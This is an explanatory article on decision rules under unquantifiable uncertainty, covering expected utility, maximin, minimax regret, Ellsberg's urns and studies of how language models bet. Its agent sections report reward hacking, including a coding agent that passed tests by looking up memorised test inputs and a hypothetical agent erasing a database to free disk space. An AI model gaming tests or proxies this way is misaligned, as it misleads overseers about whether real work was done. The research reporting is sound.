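# Ambiguity aversion and pessimism in agents facing unquantifiable uncertainty

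## Acting when probabilities cannot be given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. Under the standard theory, the agent should weigh each possible result by its probability. This is easy to follow at a roulette table but much harder for a government deciding whether to allow a new technology, because often the evidence does not support any particular probability. Economists call that situation Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Economists, statisticians and, more recently, AI researchers have proposed many rules for acting in it. Most of these rules are pessimistic in some way, giving extra weight to how badly things could go. Their proponents disagree about whether such caution means giving up the standard theory or only applying it well.

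### Expected utility

To describe a decision, theorists list the actions open to the agent, the states of the world that the agent cannot control, and the outcome that each action leads to in each state. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit, where the main thing she needs to know is the weather. With some invented utilities, her problem looks like this:

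| | Weather holds | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | reaches the summit (100) | serious injury (−400) |
| Stay in the valley | quiet day (0) | quiet day (0) |

The expected utility of an action is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. If the chance of a storm is 10 percent, climbing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−400) = 50. Staying has an expected utility of 0, so she should climb. If the chance is 30 percent, climbing comes to −50, so she should stay. The two actions have equal expected utility when the chance is 20 percent.

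Her decision therefore depends on one number, which she may not have. She can look up weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how good they are and whether they apply to this mountain on this day.

### Knight's distinction and Savage's answer

Economists usually call uncertainty that no one can measure "Knightian uncertainty", after the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that someone can measure. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. A fire insurer cannot tell which houses will burn this year but has a good idea how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, generally because the situation is too close to unique. John Maynard Keynes drew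 much the same distinction in 1937, writing "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

Knight also conceded that when a decision stands entirely alone, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinion into rough odds and treat it like any other gamble. He thought such isolated decisions were rare, and the one exception he named was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Modern advocates of precaution think the distinction matters most in exactly those cases, so they cannot simply cite Knight in support.

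The most influential case against giving the distinction any role in rational choice is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage started from preferences between actions, without assuming any probabilities. The idea is that we can infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it storms than if the weather is clear evidently thinks a storm is more likely. Savage then proposed axioms that a rational person's preferences should satisfy. For example, she must be able to rank any two actions, and her rankings must not be circular.

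The sure-thing principle is the axiom that matters most for ambiguity. Suppose two insurance policies pay the same after a fire and differ only in what they pay after a flood. The choice between them should depend on the flood payments alone, so raising both fire payments by the same amount should not reverse it. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms ranks actions as if she assigned one definite probability to every event and maximised expected utility, and that her preferences determine those probabilities.

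On this view, the mountaineer's ignorance does not justify a special decision rule. If she climbs, she acts as if the chance of a storm were below 20 percent, and if she stays, she acts as if it were above. Since she has to do one or the other, she may as well act on consistent probabilities.

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, set out the main objection, that the axioms require people to have a probability without specifying which. They imagine a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. Five medical websites they consulted in May 2010 gave estimates of 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 percent. Savage's theory permits him to adopt any of these figures, or his own. Gilboa and Marinacci question whether it is rational to base a weighty decision on an arbitrarily chosen number when he could admit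 that he does not know.

The objection is fair, but it does not show that ranges of probabilities are better. A man who puts his risk between 25 and 53 percent has also picked his endpoints, from whichever websites he happened to find. The range reflects his evidence more honestly, but unlike a single probability, it does not automatically determine what he should do. An action may look good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so he needs a further rule to choose.

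### Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and unawareness

People can be cautious for quite different reasons, and the ordinary word "risk-averse" blurs them.

Expected utility theory can explain risk aversion in the strict sense, which arises even when the probabilities are known. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, takes an even gamble between winning and losing £5,000. A risk-averse person refuses it even though the average payoff is zero. The standard explanation is that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has more of them. If she owns £10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, refusing the gamble gives her a utility of 100, while taking it gives her an expected utility of about 96.6, the average of √15,000 and √5,000. She would pay up to roughly £670 to avoid the gamble, and this caution comes entirely from the shape of her utility function.

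Diminishing returns to money may explain why people insure their houses, but they cannot plausibly explain caution over small stakes. Stefánsson reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who, however rich or poor she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Anyone who tries to make an agent careful only by changing the shape of its utility function should expect the same problem.

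Ambiguity aversion instead concerns probabilities, and is a preference for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments of 1961 made it famous. The mountaineer shows how it differs from risk aversion, since her utilities already include any dislike of risk. She does not know the chance of a storm, so she stays in the valley. A friend then offers her a side bet in which she gains 6 units of utility if the storm comes and loses 1 if it does not. She declines that too, for the same reason. For an expected-utility maximiser, staying put makes sense only if the chance of a storm is at least 20 percent, and declining the bet only if it is at most one in seven, about 14 percent. No single probability supports both choices, though each seems natural on its own.

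A single cautious choice is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. If someone stays in the valley, an onlooker cannot tell whether she dislikes ambiguity or just expects bad weather. A designer who wants an agent to refuse one gamble can also get that refusal from an expected-utility maximiser that assigns a high enough probability to a bad outcome. Only a pattern of choices can distinguish ambiguity aversion from expected-utility maximisation. Much of the dispute about whether caution requires giving up expected utility is about which patterns people want.

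Both attitudes assume a complete list of what might happen, and often there isn't one. Stefánsson's example is solar geo-engineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which may well have consequences that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

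Someone who suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete can set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of". She must then guess how good or bad that something would be, with very little evidence. Considering a wider range of probabilities does not help her if they all cover the same incomplete list.

### Agents that learn

Computer scientists study agents that act many times and learn in between. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action given everything it has observed so far. For example, a program that manages a company's servers might have the policy "when a disk is 90 percent full, delete the oldest logs". A *world model* is a hypothesis that predicts observations and rewards from the history of actions and observations. In one world model, nobody uses the old logs, while in another, billing software reads them at the end of each month,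 so deleting them wipes out the invoices.

The *prior* is the probability the program assigns to each world model before it sees any evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability it assigns afterward. Suppose the program starts with 90 percent on the harmless model and 10 percent on the billing model, then detects that something opened the logs overnight. That event had a probability of 10 percent under the harmless model and 90 percent under the billing model. Multiplying each model's prior by the probability it gave the event yields 0.09 for both, so each model's posterior is 50 percent.

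*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. It fails if the company's lawyers need the logs for a court case and neither world model includes that fact. The program will still divide all its probability between two false hypotheses, and it may become nearly certain of one of them. This is the problem of unawareness again, and a theorem that assumes realizability guarantees nothing when it occurs.

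*Regret* is the gap between what the agent obtained and what it would have obtained by choosing the best alternative. If deleting the logs costs the company $1,000 in lost invoices and moving them to a spare disk would have cost $20, the regret is $980.

All this assumes that the program is pursuing the right goal. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they supply a *proxy reward*, a measurable objective that approximates it, such as the amount of free disk space. *Reward hacking* is scoring high on the proxy in ways the designers did not want, such as freeing disk space by erasing the customer database. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes a warning sign of reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while independently judged performance falls. This sign can miss cases because an exploit may be present from the start, or may raise the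 score without changing the quality of the work.

### Why designers of AI agents care

The designers of an AI agent have to worry about its reward as well as its model of the world. The reward is a proxy for the real goal, and the two may agree in every situation the agent met in training but differ in a new one. The training data give no sound basis for saying how likely that is. This is a fairly pure case of Knightian uncertainty, and it concerns the quantity the agent is maximising.

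Proxies also fail in ordinary situations. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would and added no new requirements. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search procedure used with it. The worst gaps grew with the size of the program, and longer search did not reliably close them. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up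 memorised test inputs in a table.

That last case is plainly a hack. Many of the others may be poor engineering, with features that work separately but break when combined. The gap in scores includes both. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which counts exploits in tasks where models use software tools, found far lower rates, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The tasks and models differ, so the two results do not conflict. Outright exploitation seems to be uncommon in some good models, but a high score on a visible proxy is still much weaker evidence of success at the real goal than one would hope. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the figures may well have changed.

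Errors of this kind are tolerable when someone can notice and repair them, as when a failed test wastes an afternoon. But some errors are permanent, which makes trial and error an unsafe way to learn. Imagine an agent facing two identical doors. One leads to a steady reward and the other to an empty room that locks forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door the agent opens, there is a possible world in which it gets locked in and its regret grows with every step. If it opens neither, it loses the reward in both worlds. No policy has low regret in both, and the agent cannot learn which door is safe without risking being trapped. To do better, it needs something from outside, such as advice from a human who knows the doors or a tighter assumption about which worlds are possible.

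An agent that does nothing will never delete a database, but it is also useless. A proof that a rule for acting under Knightian uncertainty avoids disaster is therefore not enough for a designer to judge the rule. The designer needs to know what the rule guarantees, what assumptions the guarantee depends on, and what the agent gives up in return. The agent may leave useful work undone, or others who know how it chooses may be able to exploit it.

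## Rules that use no probabilities: maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret

A decision-maker without probabilities still knows the options, the possible states, and the utility of each option in each state. Around 1950, several statisticians and economists asked whether this is enough to determine which option to choose.

A manufacturer is considering a country where nobody has yet sold anything like its products. It can launch a new product there, extend one it already makes, or wait. Demand may be strong or moderate, or it may collapse, and the firm has no sound basis for estimating how likely each outcome is. The first three columns of this table give utilities, and the other three are calculated from them.

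| | Strong demand | Moderate demand | Collapse | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 100 | 80 | −50 | −50 | 70 | 43.3 |
| Known plan | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

### Four rules

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote it in terms of losses, so statisticians often call it minimax. Under maximin the firm waits, because waiting never yields less than 20, while the known plan can yield 10 and the new plan −50.

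The economist Leonid Hurwicz wanted good outcomes to count too. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, he proposed his rule in a three-page note in February 1951. Each option gets a score that averages its worst and best outcomes, with a weight *w* on the worst:

score = *w* × worst utility + (1 − *w*) × best utility

The new plan scores 100 − 150*w*, the known plan 60 − 50*w*, and waiting 20. So the firm picks the new plan if *w* is below 0.4, the known plan if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and waiting if *w* is higher. Setting *w* to 1 gives maximin. The firm has to choose *w* itself, and evidence about demand can't help it choose. Gilboa and Marinacci's complaint about arbitrary probabilities also applies to an arbitrary *w*.

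*Minimax regret* compares options by their regret in each state, which is how far each falls short of the best payoff available in that state. If demand collapses, the best payoff is 20, so the new plan has a regret of 70. If demand is strong, the best payoff is 100, so waiting has a regret of 80. The firm picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the known plan, at 40. Sinn (1980) credits this rule to Jürg Niehans in 1948 and to Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage also let the agent randomise. If the firm picks the new plan with probability 0.3 and the known plan otherwise, its expected regret is at most 28 in any state.

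The *equal-weights rule*, usually associated with Laplace, treats all the states as equally likely because the agent has no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule the agent chooses the new plan, which has the highest average. The rule is expected utility with a prior that no evidence supports, so an agent can follow it without starting with any probabilities.

### What the rules leave out

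If the new plan's gains rose from 100 and 80 to a million each, a firm using maximin would still wait, because the plan's worst outcome would remain −50.

Maximin can also make evidence useless. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines someone with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it lowers his utility by 1. Using it raises his utility by 1 if it is sound and lowers it by 10 if it is not. Under maximin he throws the ladder away, even after a favorable test, if the test could be wrong, because trusting it leaves some chance of a fall. Minimax regret handles this case better because it lets him use the test. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and climbing a defective one has a regret of 9. If the test errs one time in ten, following it gives an expected regret of 0.9 with a defective ladder and 0.2 with a sound one, so under minimax regret he should run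 the test and act on the result.

Hurwicz's rule ignores every gain except the largest. He showed that this apparent flaw follows from conditions that look harmless. Preferences are transitive. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall. Relabeling the states doesn't change the ranking of options, and neither does splitting a state into two in which every option does just as well as before.

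To see why, suppose an option is worth 0 in one state and 100 in another. Swapping the states' labels makes no difference, so (0, 100) is as good as (100, 0). Splitting the first state in two then makes (0, 0, 100) as good as (100, 100, 0), which after reordering is (0, 100, 100). Anything in between, such as (0, 50, 100), must be equally good. By the same reasoning, an option that pays 100 in ninety-nine states out of a hundred is no better than one that pays it in a single state. Most people would insist that (0, 100, 100) beats (0, 0, 100), since it is better in one state and worse in none, but adding that requirement makes the conditions contradictory.

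An agent that assigns no probabilities to the states has to give up an axiom that looks reasonable. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares the rules by the axioms each satisfies.

The equal-weights rule violates indifference to splitting, meaning that its choice can change when one state is listed as two. Johan Gustafsson presses this objection in *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023). Suppose the manufacturer realises that either a recession or a tariff could make demand collapse, and lists these as separate states with the same payoffs. The new plan's average payoff falls from 43.3 to 20 and the known plan's from 40 to 32.5, so the firm switches to the known plan even though it has learned nothing about demand.

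Under minimax regret, the comparison between two options depends on what else is available. Suppose the firm can also place a financial bet worth (0, 0, 100), which pays only if demand collapses. The best possible result in a collapse is now 100 instead of 20, which changes the regrets:

| | Strong demand | Moderate demand | Collapse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
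| Known plan | 40 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Bet on collapse | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

The firm turns down the bet, but the offer moves it from the known plan to waiting. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the firm to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken. Waiting is also worse than tossing a coin between the known plan and the bet, which gives an expected utility of 30, 25 or 55 depending on the state, compared with 20 for waiting in every state. No assignment of probabilities makes waiting the best of the four options, although a firm using maximin would choose it too. Randomising helps in this table, but Savage showed that an unused option can change the choice even when the agent may randomise.

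Savage defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb and did not think it picks the best act. If someone had offered him an even-money bet that petrol engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970, following the rule would have meant tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, when almost anyone at the time would have refused. He thought the rule was useful when the largest possible regret is small, which often happens when a cheap observation is available. An agent can then tell a critic with a different hunch exactly how much it stands to lose, which the critic usually cannot do for their own choice.

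### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's objection

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous outside statistics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argued that they would use maximin and so judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares.

Rawls recommended maximin only for unusual situations, in which the chooser cannot estimate probabilities reliably, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

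The manufacturer's choice does not qualify, because its known plan yields 10 at worst, which is hardly a disaster, and 60 is much better than 20. Suppose instead that the manufacturer's only alternative to waiting is a plan worth (22, 21, −500). The possible gains are then trivial and the possible loss is ruinous, so maximin looks sensible. But an expected-utility maximiser would also wait, unless it put the chance of a collapse below about 0.4 percent.

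Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it roughly agrees with expected utility. His main example is a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, under maximin she must take the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however much she prefers the other job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi objected that maximin lets a danger determine behaviour no matter how small a probability the agent gives it.

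This objection seems decisive against maximin as a general rule. It is weaker against Rawls's restricted version, because people have a fair idea how often planes crash and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi's everyday examples are all like this, so they do not test the case Rawls had in mind.

Harsanyi also argued, much as Savage had, that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every choice amounts to acting on some. He argued that anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so.

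That is right about single choices. In the original three-plan table, waiting maximises expected utility only if the chance of a collapse is at least 75 percent. But someone who believed that would gladly take the bet on collapse, and a firm using maximin refuses it. The firm treats a different state as nearly certain for each option. No single probability can represent that, so maximin can't be reduced to expected utility with a pessimistic prior. Rawls's defenders can add that a probability inferred from a forced choice may be a poor reason for making that choice.

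For choosing a society, Harsanyi proposed that each person should assume an equal chance of being anyone in it and maximise expected utility. This equal-weights rule favours the society with the highest average utility. The objection that equal weights depend on how states are split has little force here, because there is one state for each person. Harsanyi could also defend equal weights on moral grounds, because they give everyone's interests the same importance. Rawls's principle instead gives absolute priority to the worst-off. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. Under Rawls's principle, she would treat the patient who is also dying of cancer rather than the one who would recover fully.

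### Precaution against catastrophe

Many environmental laws and treaties include a precautionary principle. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying sensible measures against serious harm. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, discusses a stronger form, under which uncertainty is itself a reason to act and we must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out. Defenders of the stronger form have often appealed to maximin.

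The standard objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because someone with enough imagination can describe how any of them might lead to catastrophe. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but banning them might deprive poor people of cheap food. Solar geo-engineering might go wrong in ways nobody has thought of, and so might letting the planet warm.

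Maximin compares worst cases instead of prohibiting every option that has a bad one, but this avoids the problem only if the worst cases differ. If the manufacturer's table gains a fourth state, a war in which every option yields −1,000, all three options have the same worst outcome and maximin cannot rank them. Under Hurwicz's rule, the equal worst outcomes cancel, so the firm compares only the best outcomes and picks the new plan at any *w* below 1, even 0.99. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because adding a state in which the choice makes no difference has reversed the choice. The equal-weights and regret rules give the same answers as before.

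The problem also arises in realistic decisions. In Buchak's simplified model of climate policy, limiting emissions makes drastic climate change less likely but does not rule it out, and if it happens, every policy turns out equally badly. Many real precautions work in roughly this way. Maximin gives no reason to adopt them, because it ignores how likely a disaster is.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the charge that precaution forbids everything by limiting maximin to cases where Rawls's conditions hold and the threats are realistic. Requiring realistic threats excludes far-fetched stories in which precautions lead to catastrophe. He thought climate change qualified, partly because the cost of stabilising emissions seemed manageable for the world economy.

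This meets the objection but makes the principle much less useful. If people care little about what they give up, avoiding a possible disaster is an easy choice and hardly needs a special rule. The disputed cases are those where precaution is expensive. Higher energy prices can push people into poverty, which few would call a trifling loss. A government that used maximin for every uncertain catastrophe might also spend its whole budget on the first few and have nothing left for a serious harm that was 90 percent likely. Deciding which threats are realistic also takes at least a rough judgement of likelihood, so a rule that was supposed to do without probability still relies on it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions even in his central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation do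 so better, and that these practices do not fit on any single scale from weak to strong.

A regulator with no probabilities can still compare magnitudes. In the three-plan table, waiting is 10 units better than the known plan if demand collapses and 40 or 30 units worse if it does not. Waiting therefore looks overcautious, unless those 10 units are the difference between survival and ruin, in which case the table's utilities are wrong. Maximin is a reasonable shortcut when one option has a far worse worst case and little is lost by avoiding it. Comparing gains with losses state by state, which is close to what the regret rule does, seems a better guide to precaution than the worst outcome alone.

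Like maximin, Buchak's rule departs from expected utility, but it keeps the probabilities and changes how much they count. Suppose a student has a 10 percent chance of success as a musician, worth 10, and a 99 percent chance of success as a lawyer, worth 1, with failure worth 0 in both. Expected utility favours music, at 1 against 0.99. A risk-avoidant student might square the probability of success before multiplying, which gives music 0.1 and law about 0.98. This gives worse outcomes more weight, but a large enough gain can still outweigh them, and making a disaster less likely always has some value. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of risk avoidance supports both Rawls's principle and precaution better than ambiguity aversion does.

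Her approach needs a probability for each outcome, and climate scientists have not agreed on these probabilities. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, collect twenty published probability distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Averaging them would be misleading because the underlying models share data and physics, so they are not independent. Rawls's requirement that reliable probabilities be missing is therefore partly met. But the distributions still contain a good deal of information, and an agent that looks only at worst outcomes ignores all of it. The agent could instead calculate each policy's expected utility under every distribution and judge the policy by the lowest, which applies maximin to a set of probabilities.

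## Ellsberg's urns and worst-case expected utility

Economists call the rule that applies maximin to a set of probability distributions *maxmin expected utility*. The distributions are the agent's *set of priors*, and the agent assigns them no weights. Hurwicz proposed a rule of this kind in 1951. Economists' interest in such rules owes much to some simple bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people choose among these bets in a way that is consistent with maxmin expected utility but not with expected utility.

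### The three-colour urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball at random, a player chooses whether to bet on red or on black, and then whether to bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". A winning bet pays a prize with a utility of 100, and a losing bet pays nothing. The last column gives each bet's lowest expected utility, allowing for any number of black balls from 0 to 60.

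| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

Many people bet on red in the first choice because there may be no black balls. In the second, they bet on black or yellow because they know 60 balls will win.

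No single probability of black is consistent with both choices. If black has probability *b*, yellow has probability 2/3 − *b*. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must think *b* is below 1/3. If she also prefers "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to "red or yellow", which wins with probability 1 − *b*, she must think *b* is above 1/3. Diminishing returns to money cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

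Her choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay 100. The payoff on yellow should therefore not affect her choice within either pair.

Maxmin expected utility fits both choices, since 33.3 is more than 0 and 66.7 is more than 33.3. It still fits them with a much narrower set of priors, provided some put *b* below 1/3 and others put it above. If the player is sure that there are between 25 and 35 black balls, black is worth 27.8 at worst and "red or yellow" 61.1, so her choices stay the same. The rule also explains why the mountaineer refused both to climb and to bet on a storm. If she puts the chance of a storm between 10 and 30 percent, climbing is worth −50 at worst and the side bet −0.3.

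As under maximin, the worst case depends on the option. For a bet on black, it is an urn with no black balls, and for a bet on "red or yellow", it is one with no yellow balls. A pessimistic prior can produce the same caution only until the agent faces options whose worst cases differ, such as an investment and insurance against its failure.

### How people and language models bet

Most experimenters have used Ellsberg's other problem, which has two urns. One contains 50 white and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportion. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but many would rather bet on the urn whose mix they know. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, surveyed 40 experiments that used either problem. The share of participants who were ambiguity averse ranged from 8 to 93 percent and averaged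 56.6 percent.

Some of those people may have been indifferent. Anyone who thinks both colours equally likely in the unknown urn gives each urn an even chance of winning, and may pick the known one anyway. In experiments that checked for a strict preference, the average share of ambiguity-averse participants was 51.2 percent. Oechssler and Roomets avoided ties by putting 9 or 11 green marbles in an urn of 30, with the rest yellow or blue. They classed roughly 40 percent of participants as ambiguity averse and about a quarter as ambiguity seeking.

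Experimenters often ask for several decisions and pay for one at random, which can also hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose a coin determines which of the player's two bets on the three-colour urn counts. If she picks black and then "red or yellow", she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, just as she would with the usual pair, red and then "black or yellow". If she thinks about the experiment as a whole, even a strongly ambiguity-averse player has no reason to prefer the usual pair. *Randomize at your own Risk* cites several theoretical papers arguing that this method of payment makes ambiguity aversion impossible to observe. Oechssler and Roomets therefore gave each participant only one decision.

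The player may also suspect that the experimenter has stacked the urn against her to save money, in which case avoiding the unknown bet is consistent with expected utility. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, had other participants fill the urn, so that the experimenter knew no more than the players did, and found that people then preferred the ambiguous bet. Oechssler and Roomets used a machine instead. Students hammered nails into a board without knowing its purpose, and rubber balls bouncing off the nails determined how many marbles of each colour went into the urn. Nobody could have known the odds, yet ambiguity aversion was about as common as with an ordinary urn. Chen objects that the experimenters told participants the machine was there to make the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off the bet. Suspicion probably explains part of the effect, but these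 experiments give conflicting evidence about how much.

It is also unclear whether people would stand by their choices. Chen cites a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 80 percent of participants still made ambiguity-averse choices after hearing about the paradox. But Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people sensitive to ambiguity almost always failed to work out the overall odds of a two-stage lottery, while those indifferent to it could. This suggests that the pattern is often a mistake in reasoning. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) asked people to rank how strongly they disbelieved statements about an Ellsberg urn. The paradoxical pattern was much weaker in these rankings than in bets, so some of it may come from how people bet rather than what they believe.

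Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered language models a choice between known even odds and an unknown mixture, with the same prize for each. Models that reasoned before answering almost always took the known odds, although they maximised expected value when all the odds were given. Their choices could reflect extreme ambiguity aversion, or indifference with ties always broken in favour of the known odds. Offering a slightly smaller prize for the known bet would distinguish the two. Factors unrelated to the odds also affected the choice. One model, Qwen3, chose the known bet somewhat more often when a prompt told it to feel sad, but less often when the researchers instead added a "sadness" direction to its internal activity.

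Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, six questions about preferences, one of which was the two-urn problem. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, which violated expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave such answers to four of the six questions. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility reduced this tendency only modestly. These totals cover several biases, so they are weak evidence about ambiguity in particular. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used Ellsberg-style urns to measure how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility. The study's statistical model assumes a single probability, so it cannot detect ambiguity aversion. All the models in these studies are well behind today's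 best, and newer ones may bet differently.

### The axioms behind the rule

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved for maxmin expected utility the kind of theorem that Savage had proved for expected utility. They assumed that an option's outcome in each state can itself be a lottery with known odds, so that an agent can mix two options by tossing a coin. Write EU_P(*f*) for the expected utility of option *f* under the distribution P. Their theorem, as Gilboa and Marinacci present it, is that an agent's preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms if and only if there are a utility function and a set of priors C such that the agent ranks options by

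V(*f*) = the minimum of EU_P(*f*) over all P in C

The preferences determine C uniquely, provided that C is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. They also determine the utility function, except for its zero point and unit.

Most of the axioms also belong to expected utility theory, but Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced its *independence* axiom with two weaker ones. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking.

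*Certainty independence* applies only when the third option is a sure thing. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the player gets her bet or a sure 50. Under the maxmin rule, red is now worth 41.7 and black 25, so she still prefers red. If a bet on yellow replaces the sure 50, red mixed with yellow is worth only 16.7, because there may be no yellow balls. Black mixed with yellow is worth 33.3 whatever the urn contains, because each of the 60 balls that are not red gives her an even chance of the prize. She now prefers the mixture with black. Full independence forbids this reversal, but certainty independence allows it, because a bet on yellow, unlike a sure payment, protects someone who has bet on black.

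The other axiom is *preference for hedging*, which economists usually call uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between two options, she likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. For example, black and yellow are each worth 0 to the player, but a toss between them is worth 33.3. If hedging never made her better off in such cases, C would contain only one distribution and she would be an expected-utility maximiser. At the other extreme, if C contains every possible distribution, the lowest expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome, and the rule becomes Wald's maximin.

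In 1961, Howard Raiffa used hedging to argue against ambiguity aversion. In the two-urn problem, a player who may choose her colour can toss a coin to pick it. Her chance of winning is then one half even with the unknown urn, so she has no reason to pay extra for the known one. This is a good argument about urns, but it relies on a symmetry that few real decisions have. A smoker who doesn't know his risk of heart disease can't toss a coin to decide whether to bet on getting it or avoiding it. Even in the urn problem, the player holds a bet on a single colour once the coin has landed. She values that bet less than the toss, which can cause problems when she makes a sequence of choices.

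Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the theorem doesn't imply that C contains every distribution the evidence allows. C describes how the agent chooses, so a small set may mean that she has good information or that ambiguity doesn't bother her much. Someone who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of exactly one half may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not care. The common complaint that the rule is paranoid, because it treats nature as a spiteful opponent that picks the worst distribution, assumes that C does contain everything the evidence allows.

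### Softer rules

An agent can also be less pessimistic with the same set of priors. The weighted rule applies Hurwicz's idea to expected utilities:

V(*f*) = *w* × the minimum of EU_P(*f*) + (1 − *w*) × the maximum of EU_P(*f*)

The minimum and maximum are over the distributions in C. The weight *w* measures pessimism, and setting it to 1 gives maxmin expected utility. If C includes a distribution for each of the 61 possible urns, any *w* above one half produces both of the usual choices.

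*w* is hard to separate from the set of urns a player considers possible. A player who considers every possible urn and sets *w* to 0.75 values black at 16.7 and "red or yellow" at 50. A player who uses the plain maxmin rule but thinks there are between 15 and 45 black balls gives them the same values. No choice among these bets could show whether someone sees a lot of ambiguity and dislikes it moderately, or sees less and dislikes it more.

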